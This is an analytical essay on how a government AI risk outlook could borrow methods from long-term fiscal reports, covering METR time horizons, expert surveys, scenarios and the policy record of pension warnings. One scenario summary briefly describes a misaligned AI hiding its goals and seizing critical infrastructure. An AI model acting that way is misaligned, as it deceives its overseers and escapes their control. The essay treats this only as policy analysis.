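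This design will confuse readers, because newspapers will quote the worst scenario as if it were a forecast, as they could with the OBR's debt figure of 300% of GDP. Separate chapters and plain labels would help a little.

### Every year, or less often

The OECD's 2009 study recommends annual fiscal projections, partly so that governments can't choose the timing. Eleven of the 21 countries published every year, six published every three to five years, and four published when they chose. The case for annual publication is stronger for AI because, at AISI's pace, the tasks models can complete would become about five times as long between annual editions and 28 times as long between biennial ones. The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 had the same problem on a smaller scale. The record task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and had doubled before it closed on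 11 May.

Annual reports take staff away from deeper work, and small revisions can look like news. Opinions about the long term also change more slowly than test scores. Nine months after the panel first judged how important AI would be by 2040, about three-quarters of its members had changed their ratings by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from a group that regularly revises its AI forecasts, likewise reports little change.

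An AI risk outlook could include new forecasts and projections every year and new scenarios every second year. If the forecasts looked two years ahead, each edition after the second would contain one set of old forecasts to score and another with a year still to run. Publishing every four years would save money, but it would have missed the entire rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores from 5% to saturation, and it might also miss a whole term of parliament. Publishing every two years is a reasonable second choice for a small country that relies on foreign test results.

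The law should fix the publication date, because even willing authors can be late. The *Q2.5* update got its name because the group was busy with other publications and released its second-quarter update late. A government office would have more reasons to publish late.

### Extra reports between editions

Some events should be reported without waiting for the next edition. The law could use a definition of serious incidents like California's, but a sudden jump in what models can do is harder to define.

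A rule requiring an extra report whenever any indicator left its forecast range would produce far too many reports. If the outlook had 20 indicators, each with a range judged 90% likely to contain the result, two would fall outside on average even if those judgments were perfectly calibrated. If the rule required five of the 20 to fall outside, chance alone would trigger it only about 4% of the time, provided the indicators moved independently. In practice they would often move together, because one strong new model tends to raise many scores at once, and readers would most want a report at those times.

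Before adopting such a rule, the authors should apply it to the previous two or three years. If it would have required a report every month of 2026, the threshold is too low. The extra report could be short and appear within two months, covering only what had changed and which earlier forecasts no longer held. The authors should decide whether the event has occurred, because a minister could avoid a report by denying that it had. They should also be free to publish when something important happens that the rule doesn't cover.

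### What to put in the law

The long-term fiscal laws fix very little. An AI law should fix more about time and less about content.

| In the law | Left to the authors |
|---|---|
| A publication date every year | How long each edition is |
| Forecasts for at least one year ahead, projections for at least five, and scenarios at least every second year | The exact end year of each scenario |
| A score for past forecasts and a comparison with the last edition | The indicators, and when to replace one that has reached its limit |
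| The kinds of event that require an extra report | The numerical thresholds, published in advance |
| The authors' right to publish early | The wording of forecast questions, after outside comment |

The required comparison with earlier projections may be the easiest item to overlook. The OECD found that most countries did not compare new fiscal projections with old ones, and named Australia and the Netherlands as notable exceptions. For AI, the office producing the outlook would sometimes have to run an old test alongside its replacement for a year, which costs money but lets readers follow the trend when the test changes.

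Five-year projections may prove too ambitious. If AI research speeds up sharply, the authors could find after two editions that they can't project even three years ahead. The law should then let them shorten the horizon, provided they publish their reasons and the projections that failed.

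## What methods could an AI risk outlook use?

Fiscal forecasters have five main methods: a baseline that assumes unchanged policy, sensitivity tests, shock scenarios, the fiscal gap, and an estimate of what delay costs. The forecasters measure everything in money and know how much the government owes today. An AI risk outlook would have neither advantage. Sensitivity tests and estimates of the effect of delay would transfer best to AI, and the fiscal gap worst.

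### A baseline without one unit

AI risk has no common unit like debt as a share of GDP, and AI ability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem with measuring temperature. Each degree Celsius is the same size, but no scale of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can be sure whether a new model is a large or small improvement.

The best-known measure, METR's time horizon, has this problem too. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model may finish them much faster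 than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

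A baseline for AI would therefore need several measures for each risk. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, these could include which hacking tasks models complete, how often safeguards stop a determined user, how much critical infrastructure runs on outdated software, and how many attacks victims report. The outlook could project each measure over five years, but it couldn't add them up. If models got better at hacking while safeguards also improved, the measures alone would not show whether the danger had grown. Someone would have to judge that, and the outlook should identify who did.

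### What counts as unchanged policy

Parliament sets a tax rate, which stays in force until Parliament changes it. Companies write most of the safeguards on frontier AI, such as the filters that refuse dangerous requests and the rules for testing a model before release, and they can usually change them without asking anyone. "Unchanged policy" could mean at least three things:

| Reading | What the authors would assume | Likely error |
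|---|---|---|
| Same safeguards | Companies keep today's filters, tests and monitoring, however capable their models become | Too gloomy, because companies often add safeguards to stronger models |
| Same promises | Companies do everything in their published safety frameworks, including stricter measures for stronger models | Too hopeful, if competition makes the promises expensive |
| Same protection | Companies strengthen safeguards just fast enough to keep the danger level | Assumes the problem away |

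The choice of baseline could matter as much as the OBR's choice about tax thresholds, which moves the British fiscal gap from 3.8% of GDP to 1.1%. The best main baseline would be "same safeguards", because an auditor can check it against what companies do now. A second baseline could assume that companies keep their promises, and the difference between the two would show how much the country relies on those promises.

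Analysts should assess models that anyone can download separately, because users can remove their safeguards. They should assume that these models have no safeguards and that nobody can recall them.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, comes close to a baseline. Its scenarios include no intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test new policies against them. This suits a department that already has a proposal, but the scenarios don't show what existing laws achieve.

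### How firm are the trends?

An AI risk outlook could use the sensitivity tests from fiscal reports almost unchanged, and AI researchers already run such tests. METR (2026) reported in March that other reasonable ways of fitting its curve would lower recent models' time horizons at 50% success by up to 35% and raise those at 80% success by up to 100%.

METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact and ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

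So the speed of progress is much better established than its level. If horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times in the level moves the projected date at which models reach any given level by only about five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. This possible bias is untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

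A careless choice of dates can distort a forecast more than any of this. GO-Science reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points imply a doubling every three months, whereas METR's original chart showed a doubling every four, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Over five years, the two rates lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about 32, so an outlook should fit its trends to all the models, not just two.

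The measure also ran short of hard tasks. From May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but did worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Labelling the software trend "AI capability" in an outlook would therefore exaggerate progress in some areas and reveal very little about others, such as persuasion.

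### Incidents and safety tests

The available counts of AI incidents are poor, so they would give an AI outlook a weaker starting point than accidents give road safety reports. The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of news stories about AI going wrong. According to TIME, its reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. Part of the rise comes from journalists writing more about AI. The OECD, which runs a similar monitor, warns in *AI Incidents* that press and academic reports probably cover only a small share of what happens.

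The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Using shares helps correct for growth in total coverage, but a theme's share can fall even as the number of reports about it rises. In an invented example, if fraud accounts for 100 of 400 reports in one year and 150 of 1,000 in the next, its share falls from 25% to 15% while the number of fraud reports rises by half.

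The founder of the AI Incident Database wrote in 2026, after eight years of collecting incidents, that the effort had probably reached an impasse. The proposed solution is for companies to bring their legal and engineering departments closer together, presumably because engineers know what went wrong but lawyers would prefer that they not write it down. A reporting law like California's should produce better numbers, but its first yearly count would start a new series, and combining it with the counts from press reports would create a false trend.

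Safety tests are easier to compare, because a laboratory can run the same test on each new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests that the institute has run since November 2023. They cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). These tests would be the best regular source of data for a British outlook. But a test shows only what the testers got a model to do, so a low score may mean that the model is safe or that the testers lacked skill.

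Some of the most important evidence is available only inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up the company's own research. Newsroom America reports that METR concluded AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. This matters for an outlook because faster AI research would make most of its other projections rise faster. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it, and outsiders could not run a sensitivity test on METR's estimate.

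### How to ask experts

An outlook has to use expert elicitation where measurements are unavailable. The usual approach is the Delphi method, which dates from the 1960s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again.

A study of this kind has come closest so far to providing a baseline and a policy alternative for AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three monthly rounds in late 2025. For each risk, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030, and did so under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce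 the risks.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals people did not intend) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers racing one another) | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks came out above 10% under business as usual, and all 24 stayed above 5% with mitigations. These levels are startling, and details of the study give reasons to distrust them.

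Some of the problems come from who responded. The researchers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people took part, while others nominated themselves. Participants rated only the subjects they knew, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. People who study a danger for a living may also worry about it more than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations.

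The severity scale adds to the problem, because "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Even if a government valued each life at only $1 million, a million deaths would count as a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. One expert may have pictured a pandemic and another heavy bank losses. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but the threshold there was around 800 million deaths.

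The researchers kept the mitigated scenario vague because they feared that a detailed package would anchor the answers. Experts therefore imagined different policies, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% measures their confidence in policy generally. A minister would need experts to answer the same question about a specific policy.

An outlook could do better by choosing its panel by a published rule, including both specialists and forecasters with good track records, and keeping most members from one edition to the next. Otherwise, the average forecast might change only because the panel's members changed. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel some of its old questions again.

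The office could also ask experts smaller questions than the chance of a catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out how to split an attack into steps and ask about each, using a protocol called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first answer alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. For each step, they estimate how likely success would be if AI could complete tasks of a given difficulty. When AISI tests a new model, the office can look up the estimates for the level of difficulty that model can handle.

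This is the closest AI equivalent to the OBR's method of multiplying the number of people of each age by what they cost, and it takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a panel of nine cybersecurity experts, chosen for convenience. One of its models, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, has ten steps and five levels of AI ability. That comes to 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason, or 900 for the whole panel over two rounds. To reduce the load, the researchers skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. The work still takes weeks or months of skilled people's time.

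*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes using language models as a simulated panel. Earlier studies found that such models forecast events with known outcomes almost as accurately as human crowds. In one study of scenarios, however, their ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings and skewed positive. Language models could cheaply update hundreds of small estimates between editions. But they should not make the final judgments in a report on the companies that build them, and their record on ordinary events is weak evidence of how accurate they would be on unprecedented ones.

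Finally, someone has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose that five experts put the chance of some event at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40% (invented numbers). The median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%, with 8 points of the mean coming from one expert. Saeri and colleagues report means. Whoever writes an outlook should choose the rule for combining answers before seeing them, and publish both the median and the mean.

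### Scenarios and shocks

GO-Science avoids probabilities altogether. Its 2026 scenarios update a set it developed in 2023 and published in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. For the original set, the office and more than 70 experts chose five questions that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and who would control it. They gave each question two extreme answers, making 32 combinations, and removed the incoherent ones to leave 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

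The new edition separates job losses from adoption, which makes six questions, and scores each from 1 to 5. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and safeguards contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but capable models that anyone can download spread quickly and attackers outpace defenders. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same technical progress and differ mainly in whether people keep their jobs. In "Take-Off", a misaligned American system hides its goals and gains control of critical infrastructure while governments race one another.

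Comparing "Slow Burn" with "Open Frontier" is the most useful exercise here. The models are equally capable in both scenarios, but the harm is far greater in one, which shows a minister how much depends on who can get hold of a model, something a single trend line could not show. Departments can also adapt the set of scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three with advanced AI, because for hospitals the question was how to use it and whether they would depend on foreign suppliers.

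The method has three weaknesses. The 2026 edition renamed some of the questions, rewrote every scenario and added a new one, so readers can't tell whether the outlook has improved or worsened since 2023. The scenarios also contain few numbers. The OBR couldn't cost "recession-era" unemployment, for example, without choosing a figure itself. Finally, scenarios can go out of date, as other forecasts do. GO-Science replaced its first set after 14 months because so much about AI had changed since 2023.

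Shock scenarios are harder to apply to AI. The New Zealand Treasury can say that economic shocks have cost about 10% of GDP per decade, and the OBR can include one every nine years in its model. Nobody has an average size or frequency for AI shocks, so forecasters would have to assume that an event happens and trace what follows. GO-Science suggests looking for policies that fail, trends that stop and surprises that nobody planned for. One of its examples is agreed safety checks that turn out not to work, because no test can cover everything a general-purpose system might do. An AI outlook could add the theft of a leading model and examine which defences would still hold a month later. This scenario would show where a country is weak but not how likely the theft is, so it can't be used to decide how much to spend on prevention.

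### A five-year example with invented numbers

The effort needed and the cost of delay both depend on probabilities. Every number in this example is invented. A severe event has a 0.5% chance of happening in the first year, and that yearly chance grows by 40% a year as models improve and safeguards stay the same. The yearly chances are then 0.5%, 0.7%, 0.98%, 1.37% and 1.92%. The chance that the event happens at least once in five years is one minus the chance of escaping it every year:

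Total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

This gives about 5.4%. Now suppose a safeguard, such as stronger protection against model theft, halves the yearly chance from the moment a government adopts it.

| Chance in year one | No safeguard | Adopted at once | Adopted in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.27% | 0.38% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 44% | 25% | 33% |

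Early adoption is better in every row, although the starting risk in the last row is a hundred times that in the first. The estimated loss from delay therefore applies fairly well across different starting risks. People who disagree widely about the danger can still agree that waiting three years loses roughly 40% of the safeguard's benefit.

That loss is smaller when the risk grows faster. If the yearly chance stayed flat, waiting until year four would lose 60% of the benefit. With 40% growth, most of the danger lies in the last two years, when the late safeguard is already working. Fast-growing risk makes it more urgent to have a safeguard by a certain date, but it doesn't always make the first year the most important.

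Waiting could be right if it led to a much better safeguard. A safeguard adopted in year four would have to cut the yearly chance by about 83% to match a 50% cut made immediately. The case for delay therefore depends on evidence that a much stronger measure is coming and that adopting the weaker one now would hinder it.

The natural AI version of the fiscal gap is the cut in the yearly chance that would keep the five-year total under a chosen limit. If the limit were 1%, the first row would need no cut, the middle row a cut of about 82%, and the last row a cut of about 98%. That is a much less precise result than a fiscal gap between 1.1% and 8.6% of GDP, and there is no agreed limit.

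A count of missing protections would be more honest. The outlook could list the protections that specialists think a model of a given ability needs, and report how many of them the companies have not yet put in place. The count would not measure how much each protection helps, but a minister could see whether it falls from one edition to the next.

### The objection to false precision

Many specialists would say that governments should never publish a table like the one above. Once a government prints "5.4%", newspapers will repeat it, and few readers will remember that it came from multiplying two guesses. RAND's assessors declined to give Congress a total for a similar reason, and GO-Science treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, which calculating probabilities cannot resolve.

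The objection is right about the level, and even careful presentation may not prevent misreading. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around their average estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The range shows how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but a reader could mistake it for the span within which the true risk lies. They warn that the figures summarise beliefs, not frequencies, and that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

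Ranges are the usual remedy, but for AI, ranges that reflect the evidence would be very wide. In the invented case, the evidence supports a range of 0.5% to 44%, and a narrower one would look more useful but hide that uncertainty. Scenarios without probabilities avoid the problem, but ministers still judge how likely each one is, for example when they decide to spend nothing on "Take-Off", and they do so in private, where nobody can question them.

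A better approach is to show each panel member's estimate as an anonymous dot, with the main reasons for the high and low estimates. Readers could then see whether the estimates form one loose group or two separate ones, which neither an average nor a range can show. Two groups would suggest that the members disagree about something specific, such as whether AI can automate its own research, and the next edition could look for evidence on that.

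The authors can also calculate how large the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its price. In the invented example, suppose the event would cost £100 billion and adopting the safeguard in year one instead of year four would cost an extra £200 million. Early adoption then pays for itself if the chance in the first year is above about 0.1%. The panel no longer has to choose between 0.5% and 5%, since early adoption is worthwhile at either figure, and only members with estimates near or below 0.1% need to argue the point. The method fails when nobody can put a price on the harm, as with human extinction, and it works badly when the panel's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In those cases the authors should tell ministers that the evidence doesn't settle the decision.

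## Have long-term fiscal reports changed policy?

A law requiring an AI risk outlook would be worth passing only if the outlook changed something, and the best guide is what long-term fiscal reports have changed. In New Zealand, Britain, the United States and Australia, these reports have drawn some attention and helped put pensions on the political agenda. Large government decisions made because of a report are much harder to find, and there is no good evidence that publishing the reports has reduced any country's debt.

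Long-term fiscal reports can affect attention, the political agenda, decisions and outcomes, and supporters sometimes offer evidence of one effect as proof of another. A report gets attention when journalists and voters notice it. It affects the agenda when parties have to take a position on its subject or ministers order a review. It affects a decision when a law or Budget is different from what it would have been without the report. It affects outcomes when debt, taxes or pension costs are different years later as a result. A minister can quote the Treasury's debt figure in a speech without changing the pension age, and a government can cut a benefit and restore it within a year.

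### Why cause is hard to show

Few countries have published long-term projections for long enough to study. In 2013, New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General listed nine other countries with regular reports, from the United States, where the CBO began in 1991, to Canada, which began in 2010. The reports covered different time horizons and came from different kinds of institutions, and the 2008 financial crisis hit nearly all the countries at once.

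Careful governments also seem more likely to adopt such reports. New Zealand passed its law in 2004, when its debt was low and it was already saving for future pensions through the New Zealand Superannuation Fund. This tendency can make reports look effective even if they do nothing. Suppose that ten careful countries would have debt of 40% of GDP whether or not they published a report, and ten careless ones would have 90%. If eight of the careful countries and two of the careless ones adopt a report, average debt is 50% among the adopters and 80% among the rest, a 30-point gap that the reports did not cause.

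Comparing each country with its own past controls for fixed differences between countries, but governments that adopt fiscal reforms would often have behaved differently from their predecessors anyway. George Osborne created the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 and began cutting spending the same year. The British deficit then fell, but he would probably have cut it even without the new office.

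Some effects would also leave no public record, such as a minister dropping a plan for more generous pensions after reading a projection. Defenders of the reports can always appeal to decisions like this, and nobody can prove them wrong.

A single case can still be informative if the report came before the decision, the decision-makers relied on its argument, and no stronger pressure favored the same decision. Few cases meet all three conditions.

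### New Zealand: six statements and a pension age of 65

New Zealand last raised its pension age between 1992 and 2001, from 60 to 65. A government in budget trouble made that decision more than a decade before the Treasury published its first long-term fiscal statement. The Treasury has now published six, and the pension age is still 65.

The Treasury has struggled even to get attention. According to the Office of the Auditor-General, it accepts that the reaction to its 2006 statement was muted and fell short of what it wanted. It made the 2009 edition shorter and more appealing, and believes this one was better received. By 2022 the Auditor-General, John Ryan, was still worried that governments could too easily avoid hard choices by concentrating on short-term issues, as he wrote in his office's commentary on the 2021 statement. He thought the statements needed enough in them to stimulate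 debate and help people hold the government to account, and that anything less "risks being irrelevant".

The audience has probably grown since then. Press coverage of this year's election campaign, including a June article in The Spinoff, cited the Treasury's projection that pensions could cost 8% of GDP by 2065. But the Public Service Commission's *Performance Improvement Review of the Treasury* (2026) found that the department had been losing influence inside government. Covid, high staff turnover and ministers' changing priorities had set off a cycle in which ministers trusted its advice less and talented people left. The review assessed the Treasury's advice in general, not the long-term statement, but its findings suggest that an office can get better at warning the public while ministers listen to it less.

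On the day of the 2026 Budget, the finance minister, Nicola Willis, called superannuation (the state pension) a "time bomb" that was already here, according to Newstalk ZB's *NZ First's Shane Jones says party not budging on superannuation* (2026). Her Budget did nothing about it. Stuff's *Budget 2026* (2026) called its absence a "stark omission", and reported her saying the next day that politicians would be wiser to discuss small, gradual changes than to pretend the pension would never have to change. Her party, National, had promised its coalition partner, New Zealand First, to keep the pension age at 65 when it formed the government in 2023, according to the NZ Herald, and this prevented her from raising it.

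The two main parties have also swapped sides. Labour campaigned for a higher pension age in the early 2010s, while National ruled it out. By 2023 Labour was promising to keep the age at 65, a reversal that brought accusations of hypocrisy, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Hipkins cops flak over Super age decision*. National, meanwhile, had come to support 67. In 2017 it proposed to begin the increase in 2037, but it now proposes 2044, even as the warnings have accumulated. Each party has therefore supported a rise at some point, perhaps persuaded by the Treasury, but they have never campaigned for one at the same election.

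The outcomes are mixed. Hartwich notes that pension spending rose from 3.9% of GDP in 2006 to 5.1% in 2025. That is roughly the increase to expect when a population ages and the rules stay the same. The government also stopped paying into the Superannuation Fund in 2009, the year of the Treasury's second statement, and did not resume until 2017. But net debt fell to about 20% of GDP by 2019, on the measure then in use, which left the country well placed to borrow during Covid. The fall in debt is more likely due to ministers' annual duty to set short-term fiscal targets, which dates from 1994, than to the long-term statements. Both main parties had adopted a target of about 20%.

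Hartwich fears that New Zealand will repeat the experience of Germany, where he argues politicians ignored seventy years of accurate warnings about pensions, but Germany did act on some of them. In 2007, after an expert commission recommended it, Germany passed a law to raise its retirement age from 65 to 67 between 2012 and 2031. It had already changed its benefit formula to slow pension growth as the number of workers per pensioner falls. It later gave back some of the savings by letting people with 45 years of contributions retire earlier. Hartwich considers Germany's action too little and too late.

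### What the parties promised in 2026

New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026, a little over a year after the Treasury published its latest statement, so the campaign is a fair test of whether the statement affected the agenda. *Where the parties stand on New Zealand Super* (Hibiscus Matters, 2026) compared the parties' positions in September. The table also includes New Zealand First's plan to limit the pension to citizens, taken from *New policy round-up* (Oliver, 2026).

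| Party | Pension age | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| National | Gradually to 67 from 2044, affecting nobody born before 1979 | Compulsory workplace saving (KiwiSaver) for workers from 2028 |
| ACT | To 67 over eight years | People with 20 years of physically demanding work could apply at 65 |
| Labour | 65 | No means test |
| New Zealand First | 65 | Citizens only from 2029; compulsory KiwiSaver |
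| Greens | No increase | Priority on a pension large enough for everyday costs |
| Opportunity | Not the focus of its plan | Replaces the pension with a Citizen's Income and a top-up that could later shrink for richer pensioners |
| Te Pāti Māori | No formal 2026 policy by September | Has previously wanted earlier access for Māori, who die younger on average |

The pension was clearly on the agenda, since every party in the table except Te Pāti Māori had a position on it. ACT linked its plan to debt, the Treasury's main theme, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT outline plans to raise retirement age, slash disability benefits*. But the pension affects every voter who expects to grow old, and parties took positions on it long before 2006. The proposals were also modest. *NZ retirement needs more than tinkering*, a commentary published by Auckland University of Technology, concluded that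 the election-year policies amounted to little more than tinkering. The pensioners' group Grey Power questioned the parties and found broad agreement on protecting the pension, according to its *Election Policy 2026* (2026).

The election left National and its partners short of a majority and needing the Opportunity Party's support, The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reported on 27 November. Without a deal, New Zealand would have to vote again, according to CNA's *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls just short of majority* (2026). Opportunity proposes the biggest change to the pension of any party, so the election result may do more for pension reform in a month than the Treasury has done in 20 years. It could also lead to no reform, because National still needs New Zealand First, whose 2023 policy on keeping the pension age at 65 was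 "No ifs, buts, or maybes", according to NZCCSS's *Potential Coalition Parties Policies Reviewed* (2023).

A more promising sign came in October, when National and Labour both committed to holding talks and looking for common ground, according to interest.co.nz's *National and Labour commit to pursuing cross-party accord on superannuation*. An agreement would remove the electoral risk that has stopped each party in turn from reforming pensions. But Hartwich notes that Willis and Labour's Barbara Edmonds had already agreed in an October 2024 debate that pension reform needed discussion, and nothing followed.

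### Britain: what the OBR's leaders claim

Two former leaders of the OBR make fairly modest claims about its influence. In the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025), Sir Robert Chote told peers that nobody can rerun the past fifteen years with the Chancellor still in charge of the forecast. He would like to think that the OBR had encouraged better decisions "at the margin", but admitted that the public finances were worse when he left than when he arrived, partly because of outside shocks. He thought its main value was transparency. Andy King thought the OBR had shown everyone how each Chancellor responds to bad news.

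Both men were describing the OBR as a whole, and most of its influence comes from its five-year forecasts. Chote called it an occasional frustration that these get far more attention than the long-term reports. The peers seem to have agreed, since they invited the OBR's present leaders to discuss the July 2026 report partly to publicise it.

No British long-term report has affected a Budget as quickly as the OBR's five-year forecast of December 2014 did. The forecast showed public spending heading for what was probably its smallest share of the economy in 80 years, and newspapers and broadcasters compared this with the 1930s. Three months later Osborne eased the planned cuts and told MPs that spending would return only to its share in 2000. With an election two months away, he had other reasons to soften the plan, but he plainly wanted to end the comparison that the forecast had given his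 critics.

The OBR has warned repeatedly about the cost of the triple lock, the rule for raising the state pension. In July 2025 it calculated that by 2029-30 the rule would cost about three times as much as officials had first expected. In July 2026 it estimated that linking pensions to earnings alone would lower debt in the 2070s from about 300% of GDP to about 260%, according to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *OBR* (2026). Ministers suspended the earnings part for one year in 2022-23, after the pandemic distorted wage figures, and then restored it. The Conservatives promised in 2017 to drop the 2.5% guarantee from 2020, but abandoned the idea after losing their majority at that election. All the main parties promised to keep the triple lock in 2024. Voters who benefit from the rule have much more influence over whether parties change it than the evidence two of the OBR's leaders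 can give to peers about its cost.

In July 2024 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, restricted the winter fuel payment, which helps pensioners with heating each year, to those on means-tested benefits. About ten million people lost it, for a saving of around £1.4 billion a year. She justified the cut by a shortfall in that year's budget, not by long-term fiscal pressures. In June 2025 the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, which reversed most of the saving.

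A few weeks later, facing a revolt by more than a hundred of its own MPs, it dropped a tightening of disability benefits, the core of a package meant to save £4.8 billion a year by 2029-30. In its annual sustainability report, published a week after that, the OBR noted that governments had reversed planned tax rises and, more importantly, abandoned planned spending cuts. In this case a government did act in line with the OBR's warnings, but neither decision lasted a year in its original form.

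**Electric cars.** The most successful British warning concerned fuel duty, which drivers of electric cars don't pay. The OBR drew attention to the coming loss of revenue in its 2021 report on fiscal risks. In 2022 the government announced that drivers of electric cars would pay the annual road tax from 2025, and in November 2025 it announced a per-mile charge for them from 2028. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, told peers that the per-mile charge would make up for part of the lost fuel duty. The Treasury had also studied the problem, so the OBR doesn't deserve all the credit. The decision was also easier than most, because the loss had begun to appear within the five-year forecast and relatively few voters owned an electric car. Over the same period, ministers of both parties kept fuel duty frozen for everyone else, though their published plans always assumed that it would rise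 with inflation.

The OBR has also shown that the government's fiscal rules are too loose to keep debt stable. King told the committee that debt would have to fall by 1% to 2% of GDP in each normal year to offset the major shocks that come about once a decade. The target in force when he spoke required only a tiny fall, on a very broad measure of debt. By Chote's count, chancellors had changed the rules eight to ten times since 2010, often because they were about to miss them. Lord Burns, a former head of the Treasury, asked whether the OBR should have pointed out the problem more forcefully. Chote replied that ministers set the rules and the OBR informs them.

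The results so far are poor. According to Josephs, successive governments since the pandemic have planned to cut borrowing to about 2% of GDP within five years, but it has stayed at around 5%. He called the long-term report one of the OBR's most important and said the OBR was looking for ways to raise the report's profile.

One large British decision did follow long-term analysis. Britain raised its pension age to 66 by 2020 and began moving it to 67 in April 2026. Parliament first legislated for 66, 67 and 68 in 2007, three years before the OBR existed, on the advice of a one-off Pensions Commission. The commission proposed that people wait longer in return for a pension that rose faster, and the 2007 law also promised to link pensions to earnings again. Later governments brought forward the dates for 66 and 67. The OBR was publishing projections by then, but the main argument was rising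 life expectancy, for which the government had plenty of other sources.

### The United States: more warnings, more debt

The CBO has published long-term projections since 1991, and Congress's auditor has done so since 1992. The table lists the largest budget laws of the past fifteen years, excluding the pandemic packages, and the CBO's estimate of how much each would change deficits over about ten years.

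| Law | Estimated effect on deficits |
|---|---|
| Budget Control Act, 2011 | Down $2.1 trillion |
| American Taxpayer Relief Act, January 2013 | Up about $4.0 trillion |
| Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, 2017 | Up about $1.5 trillion |
| Fiscal Responsibility Act, 2023 | Down $1.5 trillion |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act, 2025 | Up $3.4 trillion |

The figures can't be added together, because the periods overlap and the CBO measured each act against the law in force at the time. The 2013 act, for example, mostly prevented tax cuts from expiring. Compared with the other laws, the two that reduced deficits also look larger than they should, since only their estimates include interest savings.

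Both of those laws came out of standoffs in which House Republicans refused to raise the federal debt limit without spending cuts. They cited the growing debt, so long-term projections probably helped them make their case. But the same party passed the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025, when it controlled Congress and the presidency. Congress also raised the spending limits of the 2011 law four times.

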